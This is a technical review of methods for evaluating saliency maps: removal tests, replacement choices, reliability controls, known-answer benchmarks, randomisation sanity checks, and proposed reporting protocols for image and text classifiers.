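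Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients as a first choice, saying that it was consistently among the best methods for faithfulness and robustness. It averages integrated gradients over many baselines taken from the training data. Its average robustness rank on images, 4.2 out of 17, fits their claim. But on point clouds, its average rank among 14 methods was 8.0 for faithfulness and 7.5 for robustness, about the 7.5 that a method ranked at random would average.

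The rankings changed little between data sets or models for the same kind of data, but a lot between kinds of data. LIME had an average faithfulness rank of 14.7 out of 17 on images and 5.2 out of 14 on point clouds, where its average was the best of any method. Klein and colleagues left out language because it has its own saliency methods and metrics and they considered a comparison on this scale infeasible. Their results therefore give no direct evidence about text, but they fit Li and colleagues' finding that image rankings did not carry over to text.

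### Results on one data set and on another

Gevaert and colleagues were more pessimistic about whether results carry over from one data set to another. They tested 14 saliency methods on eight image data sets, from MNIST digits to large colour photographs, using 256 correctly classified images from each. The methods included DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image, and DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT maps over several reference images and takes much more computation.

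On ImageNet, DeepSHAP scored better than DeepLIFT on 60% to 80% of the images by most metrics. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller. On MNIST, which has small grey images, DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost every metric. Choosing DeepSHAP for MNIST because of its ImageNet results would therefore have taken more computation and usually produced worse maps.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Klein and colleagues compared the overall order of 17 methods, which can stay much the same while two neighbours swap places, and they limit their claim to data sets that are not too different. Gevaert and colleagues saw the reversal between images of very different sizes and complexity, and found fewer differences among their three sets of large photographs. Someone with full-resolution X-rays can use ImageNet results to get a general idea of which methods do badly, but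 should test the two or three best candidates on the X-rays.

Gevaert and colleagues report the share of images on which one method beats another, because the average scores may not show this. Suppose method A beats method B by 0.10 on 3 images out of 10 and loses by 0.02 on the other 7. A's average is 0.016 higher, but B gives the better map for most images. A developer who looks at one map at a time may reasonably prefer B.

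They also measured how consistently each metric ranked the methods from image to image, on a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means random rankings. Most metrics scored low, so a ranking based on a few images may be due to chance. They recommend using a pilot study to select metrics, then testing every method against random numbers with a paired statistical test, and only then comparing the best methods with each other. In their ImageNet example, the pilot used 64 images, and they dropped every metric whose consistency was below 0.3.

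They suggest computing only MoRF or LeRF to save time, which could mislead. They found strong negative correlations between the two scores and concluded that the two carry largely the same information. But they calculated each correlation for one method at a time, so it shows only that a method tends to do well by both measures on the same images. The two measures can still rank the methods differently, and Blücher and colleagues found that they often do.

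### Choosing the settings to favour a method

Because so many settings are acceptable, a researcher can look for the ones that make a preferred method win. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024) did this deliberately in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*. They compared LRP, the gradient and KernelSHAP by the area under the MoRF curve, where lower is better. They searched 18 combinations of settings, all based on common practice, for the one that most favoured a chosen method over its rivals. The combinations varied the size of the pieces removed at each step (three sizes), the replacement (two kinds of noise and a blur), and whether scores were normalised.

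On a set of small chest X-rays, each of the three methods could be made the winner:

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method (the usual settings) | **21.31** | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | **43.53** | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient | 25.86 | **19.61** | 19.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | **19.55** |

On the other data sets, the choice of settings had less effect on which method won. On ImageNet, the gradient won with all four choices, although its lead over KernelSHAP shrank from 3.79 to 0.45 when the settings were chosen to favour KernelSHAP. But the gradient also had the worst average rank on ImageNet over all 18 combinations, so other methods must have beaten it in many of them, and the search for settings may have missed some of these.

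Some of the reported changes probably come from the scale of the scores. On MNIST, the settings that favoured the gradient almost exactly doubled all three scores, from 25.19, 20.23 and 23.94 to 51.41, 41.57 and 49.25. Scores that add up the outputs over the steps double in this way when the tester removes half as many pixels at a time. The gradient's lead over KernelSHAP grew from 3.71 to 7.68 points, but the ratios between the scores hardly changed. For the same reason, part of the improvement a single method could achieve by choosing its own settings, such as LRP's drop from 25.20 to 7.86 on MNIST, may come from using fewer steps. Dividing each score by the number of steps would prevent this, but it would not affect the results on the X-rays, where the order of the methods changed.

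Wickstrøm and colleagues propose running every combination of settings, ranking the methods within each one, and averaging the ranks into a score called the Mean Resilience Rank. With three methods, the best gets 0, the next 0.33 and the worst 0.67 in each combination. Averaged over all four data sets, LRP scored 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The gradient had won on three of the four data sets under the usual settings, so those settings had favoured it. The gap between LRP and KernelSHAP is too small to rank them, since their standard deviations are 0.14 and 0.31.

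This makes it harder to benefit from one lucky combination, but someone still has to choose which combinations to include. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a bad choice could make manipulation worse, that the computation grows quickly with the number of methods and settings, and that the ranks depend on which methods are compared.

Suppose method A beats method B in two settings out of three. Their average ranks are 1.33 and 1.67, so A leads. Now the tester adds two methods that come third and fourth in the first two settings but beat A, though not B, in the third. A's ranks become 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while B's average stays at 1.67. B now leads, although neither method's scores have changed. The same can happen with the average ranks in LATEC. A tester can detect this by also comparing the leading methods in pairs and reporting how many settings each one wins.

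A method can also do well because its designers trained it on the score. Møller and colleagues, like Guo and colleagues, train a network directly on a measure of faithfulness, in this case the insertion area. The network's maps also did well on some measures not used in training, such as a test of their stability, and those results are more useful evidence.

Fixing the main setting before seeing any results leaves much less room to choose a convenient one. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which presents a saliency method for a family of image networks called VMamba, follows this practice. Its main test uses LeRF minus MoRF on 1,000 held-out images, with the average colour as the replacement for every method. The new method came first for both networks. A second run uses a strong blur instead and keeps the maps unchanged, so readers can tell the planned ranking from the check. Two replacements are still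 few, and both runs remove the image pixel by pixel, so they don't test larger patches, which mattered as much as the replacement in the 40 settings.

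## Checking that the test itself works

Fixing the settings in advance keeps a tester from picking a convenient test, but the chosen test may still be a poor one. A medical laboratory can try out a new blood test on patients whose diagnosis is already certain. Saliency tests have no such ready-made cases, so a tester needs other controls. The easiest is to score a map of random numbers, which should get no credit. Another is to check that the test ranks the methods similarly across images and settings. The most laborious is to build a model or data set in which the important feature is known.

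### Random maps and edge detectors

A single random map per image is a noisy control, because a random order sometimes ranks the important pixels highly by luck. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, drew 100 random orders for each of 10,000 images, averaged their scores and compared every saliency method with that average. The random baseline depends on the metric. In a MoRF test, even a random map lowers the output, so a real method should lower it much more. On LeRF minus MoRF, a random map should score 0.

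A random map easily passes the control on the difference, because its two curves coincide on average whatever replaces the removed pixels. When Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026), in *AIM*, set removed parts of images to zero, random maps scored −0.001 on the difference, close to the expected zero. They also scored the MoRF curve alone, by the average loss of accuracy as a share of the loss from masking everything. On this measure, a random order scored 0.763 and the best method 0.843, so zeroing left the real methods little room to beat chance. With interpolation, the random order scored 0.535 and the best method 0.800. A tester should therefore report the random map's score on each curve as well as on the difference.

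Random scores are also a weak baseline, because they scatter over the whole image. An edge detector draws the outlines in an image without using the model, and its output looks much like some saliency maps. Tomsett and colleagues included one in their LeRF test, and it scored best. It ranks flat areas of colour last, and filling a flat area with the average colour removes little that the network needs. Outlines do matter to image networks, so the high score is partly justified. But a test that ranks an edge detector above methods that examine the network can't show which method explains the network best.

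### Agreement from image to image

Psychologists distinguish between a valid test, which measures what it is meant to measure, and a reliable one, which gives consistent results. A reliable test can be invalid, but an unreliable test can't be valid. Tomsett and colleagues applied this to saliency tests by treating each image as a rater who ranks the same set of methods. If the raters disagree, an average ranking is a poor guide to the next image. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

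α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the disagreement between the images' rankings, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. An alpha of 1 means every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means the rankings are random. If the rankings disagree half as much as expected by chance, alpha is 0.5. Researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable.

They trained one small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, reaching 86% accuracy, and used all 10,000 test images. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, DeepSHAP, deep Taylor decomposition (which passes relevance back through the network layer by layer) and the edge detector. The MoRF and LeRF tests replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels one by one. The faithfulness test used 100 randomly chosen pixels. They ran each test with both the average colour and random colours as replacements.

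| Test | Average colour | Random colours | Average colour, no edge detector | Random colours, no edge detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoRF, 100 pixels | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| LeRF, 100 pixels | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Faithfulness | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

No value comes near 0.65. Alpha also depends on which methods are in the comparison. Including the edge detector raises the MoRF figure from 0.37 to 0.48 because it ranks low on most images, although the test is the same. Alpha also falls when methods are nearly tied, or when one method really does explain some images better than another. A low alpha is therefore a reason not to rely on the average ranking for a new image, but the tester can't determine the cause from alpha alone.

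The MoRF and LeRF tests ranked the methods in roughly opposite orders. With the average colour, gradient times input came first under MoRF and last under LeRF. Negative scores, which mark pixels as evidence against the predicted class, were part of the cause. LeRF removes the most negative pixels first, and the network's confidence was already above 0.99 on 59% of the images. Removing those pixels can hardly raise a confidence that high, but the damage to the image can lower it. On the 1,600 images with a confidence of at most 0.8, the methods with negative scores did beat random order under LeRF.

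Tomsett and colleagues also correlated pairs of tests across the images. For DeepSHAP, the drops in output under MoRF and LeRF had a correlation of 0.77. This is a bad sign, since the MoRF drop should be large and the LeRF drop small. The model apparently loses confidence easily on some images, whichever pixels are perturbed first. Faithfulness and the LeRF drop had slightly negative correlations, from −0.09 to −0.22. Since a small LeRF drop is good, these negative correlations mean weak agreement, although Tomsett and colleagues count them as a conflict.

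These results come from one network, and Tomsett and colleagues present them as an illustration that such tests can be unreliable. They advise others to repeat the checks on their own model and data. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, did so for a test that removes nothing from the image. They arranged four photographs, two of them from the class in question, in a two-by-two mosaic and measured what share of a map's positive scores fell on those two. With a ResNet-50, alpha was 0.88 for mosaics of cats and sports cars and 0.71 for mosaics drawn from all the ImageNet classes. With a smaller network, VGG11, it stayed below 0.6. A reliability figure therefore applies only to the combination of test, network and data it was measured on.

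The mosaic test also shows the limits of reliability. Fresz and colleagues point out that a method marking only a single pixel in the correct photograph would get a perfect score but give the user almost no information.

### Cases with a known answer

Checking whether a consistent test is also correct requires a case where the right answer is known. Hooker and colleagues used one to show that a deliberately wrong ranking of 16 artificial features passed a removal test that skipped retraining. More recent benchmarks build larger cases, mainly to score saliency methods, but the same cases can show whether a test ranks the correct map above wrong ones.

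Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered their own images by computer for *FunnyBirds*. Their 50 artificial bird species each have a unique combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and 50,000 training images show the birds from varying angles against random background objects. Because they render the scenes, they can leave out a beak without putting a grey patch in its place. The training images include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that matches the remaining parts, so the network is also trained on birds without beaks. They score a saliency map by correlating its score for each part with the change in the network's output when they remove that part.

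They call the measured changes an estimate of the true importances, because the method assumes that the network treats each part separately. That assumption is doubtful here because only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species, so the wings, tail and beak together are usually enough to identify a bird, and a network can do without the rest. Another of their checks allows for this by listing every set of parts that is enough to identify the species. A map gets full marks if the parts it highlights include any one of these sets, even though the network may have relied on a different one.

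Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. The ranking of the methods changed from network to network, for instance between RISE and gradient times input. The removals were clean and familiar to the networks, so whatever replaced the removed parts is unlikely to explain the change. Some of the disagreement between tests on real photographs probably isn't caused by the replacement either. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic birds don't fully represent natural images, and recommend testing on both synthetic and natural images.

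In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) retrained image classifiers on pictures, some of which had an added pattern, called a trigger, and a false label. The classifier then gives that label whenever the trigger is present, so the trigger is known to be the reason for the answer. The tester computes a saliency map for a picture with the trigger, restores the original pixels where the map scores highest, and runs the classifier again. If those pixels cover the trigger, the classifier returns to the true class. The clean picture supplies the replacement values, so the tester doesn't have to choose them.

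Yang and colleagues set out four criteria that a benchmark should meet:

- The test must not change the model, as ROAR does by retraining.
- The inputs must stay like the training data, which ordinary removal tests violate.
- There must be a known answer to check the scores against.
- The test's result must change when the map changes.

Yang and colleagues gave each benchmark up to one point per criterion. Their own scored 3.5 out of 4 and the others between 2 and 3. The criteria are sensible, but the same team wrote them and rated its own benchmark alongside the others. They concede that their benchmark can't completely remove the shift in the inputs. It also meets the first criterion only in a limited sense, because the classifier it uses throughout has been altered and is not the one a user wants explained. The altered classifier responds to a trigger, one compact cue that overrides everything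 else, while a classifier of ordinary photographs combines many weaker cues. If the altered classifier responds to only half of the trigger, a map that marks just that half is accurate but loses points for omitting the rest.

When researchers set a network's weights by hand, they know what it computes and don't have to guess what it learned in training. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses small networks built this way, each of which does one simple thing with a table of numbers. In one network, the weight of a feature depends on a category, as salary might count differently for old and young applicants for credit. In another, a value of 0 is meaningful, as a heart rate of 0 would be. Gradient times input always scores that feature as 0 because it multiplies by the feature's value, just as a black baseline hides a black fracture. Lee and colleagues compare these cases to the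 unit tests that programmers use to check one function at a time, and they found a discrepancy in how a popular library implements a saliency method.

This benchmark is best at catching such faults. For two of its data generators no correct map is available, so it uses infidelity or maximum sensitivity instead, and these measures need checking themselves. Even for a plain weighted sum, someone has to decide whether the correct map shows rates or contributions. Lee and colleagues deliberately left out real data, where the mechanism is unknown. If a method fails on a network with a few hand-set weights, there is reason to doubt it on any network, but passing is little evidence that it works on a network with millions of learned weights.

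### Three replacements on images, sound and brain signals

In May 2026, Hsieh and colleagues applied the first two controls to three ways of masking features: setting them to zero, interpolation, and their own method, which copies in values from an adversarially altered version of the input. That version has small changes chosen to make the model answer wrongly. They used three data sets each of images, sounds and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp.

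Interpolation needed a different method for nearly every kind of feature. A missing pixel is estimated from its neighbours, and a missing electrode's signal from nearby electrodes. For a band of frequencies, Hsieh and colleagues fitted a curve to the rest of the spectrum, and for a stretch of time they generated a random signal tied to the original at three points. The altered copy needs no such rules, which is its main advantage for comparisons across modalities.

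The table shows which saliency method scored best with each replacement, and its score. The score is the difference in accuracy between the LeRF and MoRF curves, as a share of the accuracy lost by masking everything. "Unsigned" means that the testers ignored the signs of the saliency scores.

| Features masked | Altered copy | Interpolation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image regions | SmoothGrad-CAM++ (0.538) | Grad-CAM (0.596) | Grad-CAM (0.555) |
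| Sound over time | Gradient, unsigned (0.261) | Integrated gradients, unsigned (0.307) | Integrated gradients, unsigned (0.302) |
| Sound by time and frequency | SmoothGrad, unsigned (0.431) | Gradient (0.657) | SmoothGrad (0.268) |
| EEG electrodes | SmoothGrad-Squared (0.137) | Integrated gradients (0.166) | Integrated gradients (0.500) |
| EEG over time | SmoothGrad-Squared (0.098) | Gradient times input, unsigned (0.103) | Integrated gradients (0.501) |
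| EEG frequencies | Gradient (0.258) | SmoothGrad (0.234) | SmoothGrad (0.735) |

In all six rows, the method that scored best with the altered copy was different from the one that scored best with interpolation or zeroing. Interpolation and zeroing had the same best method in four rows. Several of the differences in score between methods are too small to be meaningful. On images with the altered copy, the four methods of the Grad-CAM family scored between 0.522 and 0.538, with standard deviations of about 0.1. On EEG frequencies, the gradient and SmoothGrad scored within 0.02 of each other under all three replacements.

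The two perturbations do conflict on sound by time and frequency. The plain gradient came first with interpolation, at 0.657, but scored 0.003 with the altered copy, about the same as random numbers. The signs of the scores probably explain much of the gap. A signed gradient map ranks strongly positive features first and strongly negative ones last, and the model is sensitive to both. The altered copy shifts every feature in a harmful direction, so masking either end of the ranking does similar damage and the two curves coincide.

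The same reasoning suggests that a map of gradient sizes should do well with the altered copy, because a slight change to a feature moves the output roughly in proportion to the gradient. In the five rows for sound and EEG, the gradient or a smoothed or unsigned version of it always won with the altered copy, whereas integrated gradients or gradient times input won several times with the other replacements. The results for the two-feature model followed the same pattern.

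Random maps scored at most 0.003 in every row with the altered copy. They scored 0.088 with interpolation on sound by time and frequency, and between 0.046 and 0.126 with zeroing on the EEG features. The replacement alone can't produce such scores, and Hsieh and colleagues mention an asymmetry in the ordering as one possible cause. On images and sound, zeroing did as well on this control as the altered copy.

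To measure agreement between MoRF and LeRF, they ranked the methods by each and correlated the two rankings. They did this in 48 settings, each a combination of data set, network and kind of feature. By their count, the altered copy gave the highest correlation in 30 settings, interpolation in 10 and zeroing in 8. Picking winners at random would give each about 16. The altered copy led in 5 of 9 settings for images, 8 of 12 for sound and 17 of 27 for EEG.

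The altered copy was not always the most consistent perturbation. On ImageNet, interpolation was the most consistent for all three networks, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.82, compared with 0.49 to 0.61 for the altered copy. In one EEG setting, the altered copy's correlation was −0.04. Zeroing gave negative correlations on ImageNet, down to −0.62, the same reversal that Tomsett and colleagues saw with the average colour.

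Hsieh and colleagues chose the diagnostics used to test their own replacement. They admit that consistency doesn't prove a lack of bias, because interpolation can give consistent rankings when the filled-in region still leaks information about the class. That may explain interpolation's results on ImageNet. But if consistency can come from such a leak, consistency across the 30 settings doesn't show that the altered copy works well either. Tests with a planted answer could decide between the two, and Hsieh and colleagues list them as future work. They tested no language models, so the claim about working across modalities doesn't yet extend to text.

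### The dispute over randomised models

The same controls apply to tests that don't remove any of the input. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a check of whether a saliency map depends on what the network learned. The tester computes a map, replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and computes the map again. If the map hardly changes, the method can't be explaining what the network learned. A second check compares maps from the original network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

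The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps stayed nearly the same however much of the network was randomised. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several layers had been randomised, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost immediately.

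Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the choice of images could explain the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so the maps for a trained network and a random one could both mark the digit, and the trained network's map would be right. They therefore built tasks where they knew which object the map should mark. In one, the picture contained a digit and sometimes a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to identify the shape. In another, two small photographs appeared together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation, like the gradient, now passed, with maps that differed from those of a random network and marked the correct object.

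The evidence is example maps rather than measurements, but it is enough to show that guided backpropagation does depend on the model for some tasks. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a method must depend on the model, but they conclude that this check, done carefully, may be too weak to tell the methods apart.

The check also fails the random-map control if testers use it to rank methods. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that maps of pure noise get close to the best possible score. The usual measure, structural similarity, depends on how much two maps vary together, and unrelated noise maps do not vary together. This favours noisy methods such as the gradient. In an occlusion test using patches from a blurred copy of the image, Binder and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with guided backpropagation and several versions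 of layer-wise relevance propagation well ahead of the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients.

They also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when some layers are randomized. If the lower layers of a network filter out the flat surface of a lake, no change to the layers above can make the lake affect the output. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so randomizing one layer does not completely change the output. In a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after such a change were clearly correlated. A map that changed completely would then misrepresent the network, much as a constant map would if the output had changed completely.

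Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, ran the check on both kinds of data. On photographs, maps from integrated gradients kept the structure of the picture because the method multiplies by the difference between input and baseline. Without that factor, the maps soon looked random. With a BERT model on sentences from film reviews, the maps became dissimilar with or without the factor. They explain that adding up the scores for a word's embedding cancels the factor's effect.

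They conclude that results for images don't carry over directly to text, but they used structural similarity for images and cosine similarity for text. When they used rank correlation on the images instead, it was close to zero after the first layer was randomised, with or without the factor, so part of the difference between images and text comes from the measure.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) propose two ways to repair the check. One reduces the influence of noise by sampling. The other measures how much more complex the map becomes when the whole network is randomized, instead of comparing maps. Hedström and colleagues report that both made the check more reliable. The second should also keep a map of random numbers from scoring well, since such a map is as complex before the change as after it.

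## Writing a protocol that others can repeat

Boggust and colleagues gathered published results on saliency methods into one table, with 33 tests as rows and 25 methods as columns. People can easily read too much into a table like this, and the usual mistakes show what a new study needs to record.

### Reading a published comparison

Each of the 825 cells in the table holds a pass, a fail or an inconclusive result, or is grey because none of the reviewed papers ran that test on that method. Most cells are grey, because evaluation papers usually cover only a few methods. The rows include fifteen tests of input sensitivity and eight of model sensitivity, but only five of perceptual correspondence, three of minimality and two of label sensitivity. Researchers have tested integrated gradients for input sensitivity much more thoroughly than Grad-CAM, so integrated gradients has had more chances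 to fail.

If one method passes a test and another fails a different test, the results don't show which method is better. Suppose both tests have a pass mark of 0.5. Method A scores 0.6 on the first test and passes, and method B scores 0.4 on the second and fails. If someone ran the other two combinations, B might score 0.9 on the first test and A might score 0.1 on the second, which would make B better on both. In practice, papers that report such results have probably also used different models and data, which makes the comparison even less certain.

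The marks depend on who assigns them. Integrated gradients got a mixed result in Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation check, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey that Sarpong and Commey published in July 2026, marks it as a pass. The survey marks the Grad-CAM family as partial because the variants differ, although Grad-CAM itself passed. Where a paper had its own controls, such as a random baseline, Boggust and colleagues used them to assign marks, and they want a written summary next to every mark. Sriram and Conati (2023), in *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods*, added formal thresholds to an existing sensitivity test, so that the verdict follows from a stated rule.

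Studies of the same method can also conflict. Klein and colleagues compared 18 earlier evaluations and found contradictory verdicts on Grad-CAM, depending on the set-up. VarGrad greatly improved on the plain gradient in Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test, but Klein and colleagues found that such additions brought no substantial gain in faithfulness or robustness. Only Hooker and colleagues retrained their networks, so both results may be correct for what each study measured.

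Sarpong and Commey suggest an order of checks for two saliency maps that differ, which also works for two published test results. The first check is whether both maps explain the same output and score features of the same size. The second is whether they represent an absent feature in the same way. The third is how much of the gap comes from approximation, which can be measured by rerunning each method with more samples or steps. Only a gap that remains after these checks is a real disagreement. A reader comparing test results also has to check that both studies used the same replacement value and reported a random map's score.

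### What a protocol has to fix

Many papers leave out the details needed for these checks. A removal test can be repeated only if the protocol specifies all of the following.

| What to fix | Why |
|---|---|
| The claim tested | It decides whether the change should alter the output or leave it alone |
| The model and the output scored | A feature can move the raw class score without moving the probability |
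| The unit | Pixels, squares, word pieces and words can give different rankings |
| The perturbation and replacement value | Changing the replacement alone can reverse a ranking |
| The perturbation strength | Heavier removal makes inputs less like the training data |
| The removal order | MoRF and LeRF often rank the same methods differently |
| The score | A curve that stops early can have a different winner from the full curve |
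| The data sample | The best method changes from image to image and between data sets |
| The random baseline | Nobody can tell a good score from a poor one without it |
| The handling of signed scores | Ignoring the signs can raise or lower a method's rank |
| The settings of each saliency method | The baseline can decide whether integrated gradients passes |

The choice of output scale needs more care than it usually gets, because a feature can affect a class's raw score without affecting its probability. Suppose a classifier gives two classes raw scores of 5 and 3, so the first has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88. If removing a feature lowers both scores by 2, the first class's raw score falls to 3, but its probability stays at 0.88. Lee and colleagues built one of their test networks with features that add the same amount to every class score, and they penalise maps that give those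 features importance for the class probabilities.

The unit also affects scores that involve no removal. Klein and colleagues measured how concise each map was with three metrics that treat every pixel separately. Grad-CAM and attention maps, which mark compact areas, scored as more complex than maps that pick out single pixels. Klein and colleagues thought a human viewer would find the maps with compact areas simpler.

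A protocol also needs a rule for ordering pixels with tied scores. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, a map with the same value everywhere scored exactly 0 on MoRF for a ResNet-50, far below a map of random numbers. Removing pixels in any order would have lowered the output, so the software probably removed nothing when all the scores were equal. Ties are common in real maps because Grad-CAM sets every negative value to zero. Breaking them at random with a fixed seed is simple and easy to repeat.

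Rescaling the maps can change what a signed score means. Kowsar (2026) compared 11 explanation methods on ImageNet and ten sets of medical images, and rescaled every map to run from 0 to 1 before computing any metric. This keeps the order of the features, so removal curves stay the same. But scores of −1, 0 and 1 become 0, 0.5 and 1, so a feature scored as having no effect ends up with half the maximum score, and infidelity would change.

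*Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) examines tests that compare a saliency map with an outlined region, such as a lesion. The tester has to choose how high a pixel must score to count as marked, and this threshold can decide the result regardless of the quality of the maps. The paper proposes averaging over all thresholds instead. It also reports that performance varied with lesion size, with improvement factors from 0% to 269%, so a protocol for such data should state the lesion sizes in the sample.

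Boggust and colleagues list the settings of 11 saliency methods. The plain gradient and gradient times input have none. Integrated gradients needs a baseline and a number of steps, Grad-CAM needs a layer and a method for enlarging its coarse grid, and RISE needs a value for masked pixels and rules for making the masks. Klein and colleagues chose such settings by looking at the maps for each data set, then checked that other reasonable settings hardly changed the standing of the five best methods. Few teams have the computing time for that check, but any team can report its settings.

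### What images and text can share

An image protocol and a text protocol can have the same claim, removal order, score and controls, and remove the same share of units. The unit and the replacement value have to differ, because square patches apply only to images and mask tokens only to text.

Removing the same share doesn't make the two tests equally severe. The following way of matching them is a proposal, not an established practice. The tester removes units in random order, which the random baseline requires anyway, and computes how much of the possible loss has occurred:

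loss = (f(x) − r) / (f(x) − e)

Here f(x) is the output for the original input, r is the average output after random removal, and e is the output when everything has been replaced. A loss of 0 means the removal had no effect, and a loss of 1 means it lowered the output as much as replacing the whole input. Dividing by f(x) − e matters because a classifier's output can't fall as far with two classes as with 1,000. In this invented example, f(x) is 0.90 for both classifiers, and e is 0 for the image classifier and 0.50 for the text classifier.

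| Share removed at random | Image output | Image loss | Text output | Text loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.675 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.85 |

Removing 20% of the units causes a quarter of the largest possible drop in performance for the image classifier and half for the text classifier. The tester should therefore compare the methods' results on images at 20% with those on text at 10%, and also report both full curves.

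The idea resembles the rule of Kiourti and colleagues, who count inputs as similar by the model's output. Matching by output still leaves several things unequal:

- The image may have 196 units and the review only 20, so the text curve is much coarser.
- The same loss can have different causes. One model may be missing information while the other is reacting to a strange input.
- An average hides reversals. In the review "The plot is never uninteresting", removing "never" took the output from 0.90 to 0.05, below the 0.50 for a review with nothing informative left. The loss for that removal is 0.85/0.40, or about 2.1.
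- The formula breaks down when f(x) and e are close. If they are 0.90 and 0.88, a drop of 0.01 counts as half the possible loss. The tester should set such inputs aside and report how many there were.

### Two specimen protocols

The table fills in every item for two removal tests, one on an image classifier and one on a text classifier. The numbers are reasonable starting points, and a tester with another model should try them on a small pilot sample before settling on them.

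| Item | Image classifier | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The regions a method ranks highest are those this model's prediction depends on most | The same, for words |
| Model | A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the weights file named | A BERT model trained on film reviews, with the weights file named |
| Output scored | Probability of the class predicted for the original input | The same |
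| Unit | 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, adding up the pixel scores in each | Whole words, adding up the scores of their pieces |
| Main replacement | The same square from a copy blurred with a standard deviation of 10 pixels | A mask token for each word piece |
| Second replacement | Average colour of the training images | Blocking the word inside the model's attention |
| Strength | 10% to 100% of the squares, in steps of 10%, with results also at matched loss | The same, rounded to whole words |
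| Removal order | MoRF and LeRF, with ties broken at random | The same |
| Score | LeRF average minus MoRF average for each input, and the gain over random order on each curve | The same |
| Data sample | 1,000 test images, one from each class, drawn at random | 1,000 test reviews of 10 to 300 words, half of them favourable |
| Random baseline | 20 random orders for each image | 20 random orders for each review |
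| Control that ignores the model | An edge detector | Rarest words first |
| Signed scores | Signs kept, then a second run with absolute values | The same |
| Gradient times input | No settings | The gradient times the embedding, summed for each word piece |
| Integrated gradients | 200 steps from an image of the average colour | 200 steps from embeddings of zero |
| LIME | 1,000 samples that replace squares with the average colour, five seeds | 1,000 samples that drop words, five seeds |
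| Verdict | A method passes if it beats random order on both curves with both replacements. It ranks above another only if its score is better with both. | The same |

The main replacement in each column is one that none of the three methods uses to make its maps. Interpolation would suit small squares, but it fills each gap from the surrounding pixels, so e would be undefined once every square is removed. A strongly blurred copy avoids this, provided that the model gives the fully blurred image a probability near zero. For text, mask tokens are the weak point because the classifier may never have been trained on them. If the tester trains it further on damaged reviews, the results apply only to the new model.

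Grad-CAM isn't in the table because it needs a convolutional layer, which BERT does not have. Someone testing on images can add it, but should leave it out of any comparison between the two columns.

For each replacement, the random baseline takes 9 × 20 × 1,000 = 180,000 runs of the model, since every order gives the same input at 0% and 100%. Testing one set of maps takes 18,000 runs. Making the maps can take longer than testing them. Boggust and colleagues found that LIME took on the order of ten seconds per image, so five seeds for 1,000 images would take about 14 hours.

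A test of whether maps stay steady under noisy perturbations needs different entries in several rows. The claim is that the map changes little when the model's response changes little. The perturbation is slight noise for images and synonym swaps for text. To match the two, the tester adjusts the noise and the number of swaps until the same share of altered images and altered texts, say 10%, changes the probability by more than a set limit, such as 0.02. The score is the rank correlation between the maps before and after the change. The earlier checks on outputs, random seeds and constant maps still apply.

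### Checklists, test suites and toolkits

Existing attempts at a standard each cover a different part of the protocol. Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist standardises what a paper reports about a saliency map. Three items define the question: the model and its output, the features and how the map displays them, and the baseline. Four describe the method, including what replaces an absent feature, which axioms hold, and the number of samples and seeds. The last three cover evidence: a randomisation check, at least one metric each for faithfulness and stability, and the known weaknesses that apply. They describe the checklist as a proposal that no community has yet ratified.

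Their filled-in example explains a ResNet-50 with integrated gradients. It specifies the raw class score, a baseline blurred with a standard deviation of 30 pixels, and 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. Anyone could recompute the map from this. But for the test it gives only the area under the insertion curve, "insertion AUC = 0.74". It omits the starting canvas, the number of pixels restored at each step, the sample, and the score of a random map, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. The checklist would need a few more lines to cover the test as thoroughly as the map.

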